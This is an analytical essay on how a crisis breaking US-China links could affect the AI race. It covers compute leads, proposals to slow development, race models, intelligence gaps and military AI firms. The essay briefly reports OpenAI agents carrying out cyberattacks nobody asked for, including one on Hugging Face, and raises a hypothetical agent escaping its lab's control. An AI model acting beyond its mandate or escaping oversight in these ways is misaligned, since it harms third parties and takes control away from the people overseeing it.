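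Chinese companies have also had access to American technology. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials began mapping legal overseas chip rentals after the release of Kimi K3. Anthropic attributes the small gap to such loopholes, distillation and the talent of Chinese researchers. It argues that efficient methods cannot replace compute, because researchers need compute to discover them.

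In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved against smuggling, rentals and distillation at the same time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the American lead to grow to nine months, from between three and six. It is too early to test this forecast, because the models released in November were trained before these measures. The small gaps of the past may therefore be a poor guide to how far China would fall behind in a crisis that cut off smuggling, rentals and distillation all at once.

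Even if American and Chinese models were equally capable, the country with more compute could run more copies of them. Parrack calculates that a nine-to-one advantage in compute would let the United States deploy about nine times as many AI workers, including in military roles. The Chinese government could therefore have reason to fear a wide compute gap. But the extra copies would matter less in a contest that depended on the number of drones.

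### Amodei's case for slowing both countries

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American companies to slow down but doesn't want China to overtake them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to control. The second was that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

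Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with China. He also asked the American government to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China and to restrict smuggling and overseas rentals. In November, he repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". According to Rhodium Group's summary of the argument, the United States can safely slow its development only if China slows too.

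A simple calculation shows why the size of the lead matters. Let L be the American lead in months. Suppose the United States slows to a fraction r of its full speed while China moves at a fraction f of that same speed. If f is greater than r, the lead lasts for

L ÷ (f − r) months

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The United States could gain one year by working at half speed for 24 months. With a 12-month lead, it could do this even if China continued at full speed, because China would take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 24 months to catch up. If the US lead were only three months, China would have to slow to about 63 percent of full speed. If controls could produce the 12-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, the United States would not need China's agreement to gain that year.

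Anthropic has already slowed down slightly on its own. Parekh reports that it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The pretraining delay shows that a leading company will sacrifice some progress for caution even when China is only months behind, but it does not slow OpenAI or Google. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

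The most serious objection to the plan comes from one of those forecasters. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making AI safe enough would require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Gaining five extra years would take ten years of development at half speed. Even if the United States started 12 months ahead, China would have to slow to 60 percent of full speed to avoid overtaking it in that time. That is nearly as much as the United States would slow, and China probably would not do it without an agreement. Lifland favors pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious about a deal, and slowing China down only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race.

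Parrack raises the opposite objection, that the United States could slow down without losing any of its lead. American laboratories have so much more compute that they could match the speed of Chinese research with a fraction of it and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack admits that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or copy them through distillation, and that American laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state. This is a serious problem because the lag in released models is shrinking. If American research is really almost twice as fast, Chinese companies must be making up much of the difference by copying. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and supports the three export-control bills that Amodei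 backs.

Chinese critics reject the combination of cooperation and controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These criticisms suggest that the Chinese government would see the controls as an attempt to win the race, though they don't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

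Crisis decoupling would bring the controls that Amodei wants but would probably make an agreement with China much harder to reach. If one or two extra years are enough to make AI safe, a longer American lead might still provide them, but only if American companies also agreed to slow down and China could not steal their models. If safety takes as long as Lifland expects, the longer lead could not make up for losing the chance of an agreement.

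## What is lost when data and research stop crossing the border

An agreement to slow down would be hard to keep if neither country could see what the other was doing. According to premise 3, decoupling would prevent each side from seeing the other's work and lead it to plan for the worst. Whether this is true depends on which kind of "data sharing" stopped. The phrase can mean training data, published research, open-weight models and code, or information about each side's capabilities and safety practices, and a government would learn very little about its rival from some of these.

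### What crosses the border now

Most AI training text comes from the public web, which companies in either country can copy. Both countries' limits on data transfers mainly cover personal and sensitive data. Since April 2025 the US Justice Department has banned or restricted many transfers of Americans' personal data to China, including transfers of the genomes of more than 100 people or the health records of more than 10,000. A Chinese company must pass a government security review before it exports what the law calls "important data" or the personal information of more than a million people. A crisis could end the remaining transfers, which would hurt medical research and multinational companies more than developers of language models. Losing them would barely affect premise 3, because data such as hospital records don't show how good a rival's AI is.

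American export controls do not cover published research, but joint research is more vulnerable to restrictions. When the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies. In 2026 American lawmakers proposed banning all research collaboration between the two countries, according to the journal Science. China restricted foreign access to parts of CNKI, its largest academic database, in 2023. A crisis could stop joint projects and visits within weeks, but researchers could keep reading each other's papers as long as both sides published them.

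Published code and model weights also fall outside American export controls, and China's proposed controls would exempt open-source releases that are already public. A crisis could stop new releases, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Neither country has to tell the other about its AI capabilities or safety practices. Each learns about them from papers, released models, test results, conferences, people who change jobs, and spying. The AI dialogue that the two governments set up in September 2026, which includes a channel for reporting incidents, is one of the few official sources. Past disputes suggest the dialogue would not survive a crisis. China cut off high-level military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and did not agree to resume them until November 2023. In July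 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over US arms sales to Taiwan.

### How less information could lead to more racing

Suppose a government is deciding how much military AI capacity it needs to match its rival, and it thinks that falling short by one unit would cost nine times as much as building one unit too many. Its cheapest plan is to build enough to match the rival in this share of the possible cases:

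cost of a shortfall ÷ (cost of a shortfall + cost of an excess) = 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90%

If a country's best estimate of its rival's capacity is 100 units, with a standard deviation of 10, it should build about 113. If a break in contact raises the standard deviation to 40, it should build about 151, even though its best estimate is still 100. The rival then notices or suspects the larger build-up and makes the same calculation.

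Whether more uncertainty leads a government to build more or less depends on which mistake it fears more. If officials thought overbuilding was worse, perhaps because a rushed system might escape human control, they would build less. Fear of war would probably make them worry more about building too little.

### The bomber and missile gaps

In the 1950s American officials overestimated the Soviet bomber force. At an air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same ten bombers past the reviewing stand six times, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear weapons. American analysts extrapolated from the display, and supporters of air power pressed for more American bombers. A year later U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found none of the new Bison bombers. On that evidence the White House refused the Air Force's requests for extra B-52s. But it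 kept the flights secret, so the public argument over a "bomber gap" continued.

The "missile gap" concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles. American intelligence agencies had projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 of them on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 they estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the number at about 50, partly because he thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated substantial missile strength. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the actual totals in 1961 as 40 American missiles and 4 Soviet ones.

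Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a historical study for the CIA, attribute the mistaken belief in a missile gap to Soviet secrecy, limited intelligence collection, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and real Soviet successes in missile tests. They write that intelligence agencies eventually found the gap to be "merely a product of ignorance". By then the American government had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes.

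This is the best historical support for premise 3, but missing information was only part of the cause. British analysts made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs from much the same raw intelligence, so American assumptions must explain some of the error. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) argued that its estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It attributed the crisis to the impression made by publicly visible Soviet missile and space flights from 1957 onwards.

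Better information made forecasts more accurate but did not end the build-up. The 1961 U.S. estimate predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and a later estimate in the State Department's records put the number at 105 to 120 that October. The United States still had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, four years after its agencies had corrected their estimate of Soviet launchers.

AI would be harder to count than missiles. Satellite photographs of a data centre can help analysts estimate how much electricity it uses, but they can't show how capable the model inside is.

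### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Several formal models contradict the idea that information calms a race. In the first version of *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams. An enmity of 1 again means a team considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and the maximum shown, and a higher maximum makes skill matter more relative to skipping precautions.

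| Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own capability | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Decoupling would move the two countries from the last column towards the second-to-last. That shift makes the race more dangerous in the first row, changes nothing in the second, and makes the race safer in the third.

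This is because the danger has a different cause in each case. When both capabilities are public, a leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. When they are private, a team takes risks if its own capability is low, so a reckless team usually wins only if the other team is also weak. The more widely capabilities vary, the less likely it is that both teams are weak.

In this model the better score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that the chance of winning is

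1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

A state's lead is its advantage minus what it loses by taking precautions, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. In the model's main example, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives a 95 percent chance.

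It is unclear whether the AI race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states consider a race decisive when they are confident about how research will progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it spent heavily and in secret. AI developers can predict fairly well how extra compute will improve a model, which suggests that the AI race is decisive. But the large American advantage in compute has produced a lead of only a few months, which suggests that it is not.

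Emery-Xu and colleagues also use historical cases to illustrate how much risk a state takes when it is behind or believes it is.

| What each side knows | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own capability | Low risk: South Africa's secret nuclear programme | High risk: the ICBM race |
| Both capabilities | High risk: the space race | Low risk: countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

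South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race, but the Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik made the United States hurry to launch its own satellite within four months. These two cases were chosen to fit the theory, so they do not test it.

Ignorance could either calm or feed an AI race. American and Chinese models are now close in capability, and each side can see much of what the other has released, as in the space race. Hiding their progress might lower the risk if the gap stayed small. But decoupling in a crisis would probably widen the gap while hiding it. That would make the situation more like the ICBM race, in which the United States was ahead but believed it was behind. A long lead would help American companies slow down only if the American government knew about it.

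Uncertainty about the technology could have a calming effect. Roussel and colleagues point out that a leader who knows exactly what it takes to build superintelligence may be confident enough to race, whereas uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has stopped its research. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if the other does too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each finds out only after a long delay, the firm that stops first falls behind and is still in danger while its rival continues, so both may race until the disaster happens.

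Trust also matters, because each firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. When it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. At that level, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but very fast detection makes it safe again for a firm to stop first. A crisis would probably both reduce trust and slow detection.

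Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can change speed at any time and are in danger only when AI capabilities get ahead of safety research. Each firm sees the other's progress after a fixed lag, so a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival can respond. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive.

The model can give the longest lag that mutual restraint would survive. Suppose that:

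- safety research advances at half the firms' top speed
- a year of development at top speed raises a firm's own profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent
- firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year
- getting ahead of safety research brings a constant yearly risk of disaster

Restraint can survive a lag of up to about 10 months if that risk is 6 percent, and up to about 32 months if it is 7.5 percent. Below 5 percent, restraint fails however short the lag is, and at 10 percent or more it can survive any lag. A crisis that lengthened the lag from 6 months to 18 would rule out restraint at a risk of 6 percent but not at 7.5 percent. These inputs are invented. Openness permits restraint but does not guarantee it, because mutual racing remains possible at any lag.

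Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their findings are compatible with Armstrong's because the two concern different kinds of information. A country can be tempted to cut corners when it learns that a rival is close behind, but it has a reason to slow down if it learns that the rival has done so. Premise 3 is therefore strongest when both countries would like to slow down and weakest when neither would.

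### Chinese patents and scientific collaboration

Chinese inventors now depend less on American science. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, translated the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million Chinese patents and searched 38 million scientific papers for the same technical phrases. They then calculated what share of the matches came from each country's papers. China's share passed America's in 2021.

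| What they measured in Chinese patents | China, 2000 | China, 2025 | United States, 2000 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers containing the same phrases, all fields | 1% | 26% | 32% | 17% |
| The same, in fields that the US government considers critical | 2% | 24% | 31% | 18% |
| Country where phrases less than about ten years old first appeared | 7% | 46% | 21% | 12% |

By 2025, China was ahead in AI and semiconductors, while the United States kept a small lead in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing. American scientists had introduced 41 percent of the older phrases, compared with 3 percent for Chinese scientists.

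A shared phrase does not prove that an inventor used a particular paper, and China's share would have risen anyway because Chinese scientists publish far more than they did in 2000. "Self-reliance" is also too strong a word, since 57 percent of the matches in 2025 came from other countries. Still, China's lead was larger for highly specific combinations of phrases, so common vocabulary does not explain it. Cutting China off from American science would slow Chinese invention less now than it would have in 2000. But as Chen and Esposito point out, the cutoff would still make it harder for each country to monitor the other's critical technologies.

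*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) measured how rising tension between the United States and China affected scientists. It used CVs and publication records to compare affected groups with others before and after relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Researchers in China cited American work much less, but their average output did not fall. The output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent.

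*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the papers that more than 113,000 American scientists published between 2010 and 2021. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating researchers' foreign ties in 2018, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries.

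In AI, AlShebli and colleagues (2024) analysed 5 million papers in *China and the U.S. Produce More Impactful AI Research When Collaborating Together*. Joint US-Chinese papers were relatively rare, but they had more impact than comparable papers that either country produced without the other. Matching similar papers cannot fully rule out that the best scientists are also the most likely to find partners abroad, which could explain some of the difference.

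The measured losses are modest, but they come from gradual tension, so a sudden break could do more damage. They are losses of output rather than of knowledge about the rival. The fall in Chinese citations of American work is the most relevant to premise 3 because it may mean that Chinese researchers were following that work less closely.

### Open-weight models as the surviving link

Open-weight models would probably outlast most other links, because companies already have copies. American companies use Chinese models widely. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), The Record describes a report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees. The chairmen name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and say that Chinese models are cheap, easy to customise and good. They consider this use a security risk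 and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

Official records may understate American companies' use of Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention American models such as Llama and Claude but almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek. But researchers at American companies do refer to Chinese models in their papers, so the companies may be using them without saying so in legal documents.

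If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, American companies would miss later improvements but could keep using the versions they had, whereas they would need new supplies of Chinese magnets. The American government would lose more, because it can test Chinese open-weight models directly, and within a year without releases its knowledge of Chinese AI would be badly out of date. The chairmen's recommendations would not stop such testing, but new Chinese limits on releases could.

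China's government would lose less than the United States, because it sees less now. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, and OpenAI blocks access from China. The United States can study the weights that Chinese laboratories publish, but these do not show what a laboratory has built but not released, or what China's armed forces are doing with it.

### What safety work would lose

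Published research, including work on safety, could still cross the border. The greater loss would be knowledge that people share only in conversation, such as failed experiments, near misses and how a company decides that a model is ready. These conversations matter more with Chinese laboratories because few of them publish safety tests.

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. It is hard to tell whether such statements have changed what any company does. A government that feared war might also worry that safety talks would help its rival's military, because methods that make a model more reliable at following instructions also make it more useful to an army.

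A break would also leave the two sides with less to trade. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Openness can also help with other bargains. Bova and colleagues studied a promise by AI companies to donate much of any enormous profit, which would make losing the race less bad. They found that companies would often accept a wider range of such promises once everyone's capabilities were public.

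Secrecy can also hide accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992. If the United States and China broke off contact and a Chinese laboratory then lost control of an AI agent, American developers might not hear about it in time to check their own similar systems.

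## Whether military and security AI firms gain demand and lose the capacity to innovate

Premise 4 is that a government that fears its rival and can no longer see what that rival is building will probably buy more military AI. Premise 5 is that the companies it buys from will become less able to innovate. These military and security AI firms, which include drone makers and surveillance companies, earn much of their revenue from armed forces, intelligence services or police. Laboratories such as OpenAI sell mostly to civilians, but a crisis could push them towards military customers.

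### How a crisis could raise demand

The most direct route to higher demand is a larger defence budget. Budgets were already growing without a crisis. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 percent in 2025, to about 1.78 trillion yuan ($250 billion). The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The AI budget line of $1.8 billion for 2024 covers a much narrower category, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth.

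Governments can also make urgent purchases with less competition and paperwork. In September 2026 the US Army announced more than $4 billion in contracts for defences against drones. *Army awards counterdrone contracts worth more than $4B* (Williams, 2026) reports that the total could reach $7 billion. But according to *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026), the government had so far committed only $50 million of this, and the rest depended on Congress. The announced value of a contract can therefore greatly exceed what a company has earned from it. In a crisis, Congress might release the money quickly.

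Bans on foreign suppliers create demand for domestic firms even when total spending stays the same. Since December 2025 American regulators have authorised almost no new models of foreign drones, although existing models remain legal, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture division. DJI, the leading Chinese drone maker, will lose $1.5 billion of American revenue in 2026, according to court filings cited in DroneXL's *Skydio’s Adam Bry Says DJI Tried To Buy The Company In 2014* (2026). Some of that money will go to American competitors. China has also created demand for its chipmakers this way. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had barred foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state funds.

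Commercial companies may also turn to the state when private money runs short. Bego (2026), in a Chatham House paper on defence investment and the AI race, describes large AI companies seeking government contracts and support while investors doubt that their spending will pay off. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer, but that its slow and rigid contracting deterred them. An emergency might loosen that process.

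### What the two governments already buy

The Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, according to Bego. Much of that sum consists of ceilings on what the government may spend rather than payments. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to its three million staff. In 2018, by contrast, Google limited its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up the use of AI, after strong protests from its employees.

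Newer defence companies have grown faster. Anduril, which builds autonomous weapons and the software that runs them, won its first government contract in 2019 and had at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023. Shield AI, which makes software that flies military aircraft without a pilot, raised $1.5 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $12.7 billion, more than double its previous one. Fortune (2026) reports that the company expected revenue of at least $540 million that year. The valuation was more than 23 times that figure, which makes sense only if investors expect governments to buy much more.

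Bego cites an estimate that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. So far, private investment in these companies has risen with military demand. A crisis that frightened investors could leave the companies with more orders but less capital to fill them.

The leading AI laboratories' four military contracts of 2025 were together worth at most $800 million, about 0.3 percent of the more than $300 billion that large American technology companies invested in data centres and other infrastructure that year. Military orders of this size could keep a drone maker in business through a slump, but they could not pay for frontier models.

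China publishes less about its military spending on AI. CSET examined purchasing records from 2020 and estimated that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. The estimate is old, and China has kept many contracts secret since then. The PLA also uses civilian technology, including DeepSeek's models in experiments with autonomous drones. Those models are free to download, so this use may add little to DeepSeek's revenue.

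Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *AI-tocracy*, compared records of local unrest in China with government contracts and found that unrest led officials to buy more facial-recognition AI. An economic collapse that caused unrest could therefore raise Chinese security demand without any fear of the United States. Such spending would support premise 4, but it would not be part of an arms race, because neither country would be reacting to the other.

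### Why a crash could shrink budgets

The financial crisis of 2008 shows how a slump can reduce military demand. Growth in China's official defence budget fell from 14.9 percent in 2009 to 7.5 percent in 2010. Britain's 2010 defence review planned a real cut of 8 percent over four years. American defence spending kept rising at first, but Congress later limited public spending, and automatic cuts took about $37 billion from defence in 2013, five years after the crash.

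Police budgets can fall sooner because local governments pay for much of the equipment. SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, lost about half the revenue of its city-surveillance business in 2022, when the pandemic and a property slump had left many local governments short of money. The Chinese government surely wanted public order as much as before, but it could not pay as much for it.

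The kind of crisis therefore matters for premise 4, as it did for premise 1. Fear of war would probably increase orders for military AI for several years, even if the economy suffered. A purely financial crash might briefly increase them as economic stimulus, then reduce them. If both happened at once, military AI would compete with ammunition, fuel and pay for a budget that might not grow.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

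Military demand can come with conditions a company does not want to meet. Anthropic had one of the 2025 contracts, and GenAI.mil was due to include its Claude models. The company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the Pentagon had told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into new AI contracts.

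In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bego explains that such a designation could bar the government and companies that do business with it from working with Anthropic. The company sued, and in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

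The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. That reasoning could apply to any developer that can update or restrict a model after selling it. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute complicates premise 4. Higher military spending does not help every AI company, because the government can exclude those that insist on limits, which gives their competitors a reason to drop their own. A company can also lose demand without losing its capacity to innovate. Anthropic lost a customer, but in December 2026 it still had the highest-scoring public model, which the Pentagon had made harder for its own forces to use.

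Chinese companies have less room for such a dispute. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Under the policy of civil-military fusion, the government also expects private companies to help modernise the armed forces. A Chinese laboratory that objected to a military use would probably not sue the government.

### What these firms need in order to invent

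Decoupling would threaten different inputs in each country.

American military AI firms use chips that American companies design, so a break with China alone would not stop their supply. Chinese firms are more exposed. CSET identified 97 AI chips in the PLA's public purchasing records for 2020, and American companies had designed nearly all of them. The PLA now has more domestic chips to choose from. It also needs far fewer chips than a laboratory that trains frontier models, and a smuggler can carry a few dozen in a suitcase.

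The United States, especially its drone industry, is more exposed to shortages of batteries and magnets, because China dominates the supply of both. A shortage slows the development of new drones as well as production, because engineers need to build, fly and crash many prototypes.

American military AI firms sell almost nothing to China, since the United States has banned arms sales there for decades. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence services, has declined to host its software in China. Decoupling would take little direct revenue from these companies, though it could hurt the chipmakers that supply them. Chinese drone and surveillance companies have more foreign customers to lose. DJI, for example, has already lost business in the United States.

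A company that serves many kinds of customers sees more situations in which its software fails. Skydio, the American drone maker, trains its software on flights by police forces and power-line inspection companies as well as by soldiers. Most of these customers are outside China, so Skydio would not lose them in a break with China, though it might in a deep economic slump.

Defence companies take ideas from published research but often cannot publish their own. During the Second World War, the US patent office imposed secrecy on more than 11,000 patent applications. The economist Daniel Gross found that the secrecy delayed inventions that built on the secret ones. If a crisis led governments to classify more AI research, that could have the same effect, and it would also slow companies with no military customers.

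Most classified work in the United States requires American citizenship, so military AI firms already hire few Chinese nationals, but commercial laboratories hire many. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned theirs in the United States. Losing these researchers would harm military firms indirectly, because those firms increasingly build on commercial models.

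### China's sanctions on Skydio

On 11 October 2024 the Chinese government sanctioned Skydio, which had sold drones to Taiwan's National Fire Agency. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, described the agency as the company's only customer in Taiwan. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024) and The Information's *Startups Gravitate to a New, Pentagon-backed Battery to Bypass China’s Chokehold*, the sanctions banned Chinese companies from doing business with Skydio and were part of a wider response to American arms sales to Taiwan.

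Skydio built its drones in the United States and had moved most of its component supply out of China. But Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war* notes that it still bought all its batteries from one Chinese provider. The provider, Dongguan Poweramp, was a subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK, but its Japanese ownership did not protect Skydio because the factory was in China. Bry later said that Chinese officials had visited Skydio's remaining suppliers to stop them from trading with the company.

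Skydio told customers in a letter on 30 October (Bry, *China's Sanctions on Skydio*) that it had a substantial stock of batteries but did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. It would therefore ship each drone with only one battery. It also extended customers' software licences and warranties until it could deliver the remaining batteries.

By rationing batteries, Skydio could keep shipping drones during a shortage, although the product would be worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that a drone normally comes with four batteries, and the company has enough for two months of sales but needs six months to find a new supplier. At the normal rate, it would have to stop shipping for four months. With one battery per drone, the same stock would last eight months, so shipments could continue until the new supplier was found.

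The company recovered. By April 2026 it had moved its battery supply out of China and was tripling production, according to DroneXL. The US Army had ordered nearly 3,000 drones for $52 million, or about $17,000 each. The company announced a valuation of $4.4 billion in Bry, *Strong Business, Bigger Mission, New Capital*, and said that revenue was paying for a growing share of its operations and future products. It has since launched a fixed-wing drone.

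This case counts against premise 5, at least after the first months. Skydio lost a vital input, gained military customers and kept developing new products. But this account comes from Skydio itself, and nobody has audited the company's claim to have the most secure drone supply chain outside China. DroneXL also notes that Skydio's growth depends on American rules that exclude Chinese drones, so the case does not show that the company would have recovered as well in open competition.

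A general cut-off would be harder to survive than China's sanctions, which applied only to selected American companies at a time when factories elsewhere had batteries to sell. In a crisis decoupling, every American drone maker would need non-Chinese batteries at the same time, and so would car and electronics companies. Many non-Chinese battery factories also use Chinese graphite, so they could run short too.

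The American government is trying to build up supply before that happens. TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts* reports that the Pentagon has given conditional backing to an $820 million expansion of component production by PDW, a drone maker in Alabama. Yet American rules still allow some Chinese batteries, motors and frames in drones, according to UC ANR. This suggests that American manufacturers still need them.

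### How a firm can earn more and research less

A firm's research depends on both how much it earns and where its revenue comes from. A company that sells to civilians at home and abroad has to keep improving its product or lose customers, and it can spend its profits as it likes. A fixed order for 10,000 identical drones gives a company less reason to experiment and may leave it with less profit.

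The following figures are for a hypothetical firm that spends 20 percent of its commercial revenue on research but only 5 percent of its revenue from state orders.

| | Before the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian sales at home | 40 | 40 |
| Foreign sales | 40 | 10 |
| State orders | 20 | 70 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 120 |
| Research paid for by commercial sales | 16 | 10 |
| Research paid for by state orders | 1 | 3.5 |
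| Total research | 17 | 13.5 |

Revenue rises by 20 percent and research falls by about 21 percent. In general, research falls if

(research share of state revenue × state orders gained) < (research share of commercial revenue × commercial sales lost)

Here the left side is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and the right side is 0.20 × 30 = 6. The government could prevent the fall by paying for 3.5 units of research directly. It could also offer better terms, so that the firm spent 10 percent of its state revenue on research after the crisis and its total research stayed at 17.

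The largest American defence contractors may have lost some of their capacity to innovate even as their business grew. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje et al., 2024) found that between 1976 and 2019 they merged into a few giants, and that their profits and assets rose substantially while the quality of their inventions fell relative to the rest of the private sector. Mergers may explain this better than reliance on state orders does, but either way, a defence company can prosper without remaining inventive.

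### What studies of state funding have found

The best general evidence contradicts the idea that military funding crowds out private research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) covers industries in OECD countries and companies in France. Governments might favour industries that are already about to grow, which would make their funding look more effective than it is. The economists therefore used predicted changes in defence research spending, which are less likely to reflect an industry's own prospects.

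"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent rise in privately funded research, which in turn raised productivity. If these results held in a crisis, a government could make up for quite large losses. For example, if lost sales cut private research by 15 percent, the government would have to raise its research funding by 25 to 30 percent to offset the fall.

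The study's results may not hold under decoupling, for two reasons. First, the study covers research funding, whereas under premise 4 military spending of every kind would rise, and most of that spending buys equipment. Second, it covers countries that were trading with each other. Moretti and colleagues found that government research spending in one country raised private research in the same industry elsewhere. Decoupling could weaken any such effect between the United States and China, although the estimates may not apply to China because it is not an OECD member.

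The Second World War is a closer match for a crisis. The American government paid universities and companies to research radar, medicine and many other problems. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that the places and technologies that received the most money produced more patents for decades afterwards. But the American economy was growing quickly and its factories were safe, so military demand did not coincide with a loss of supplies.

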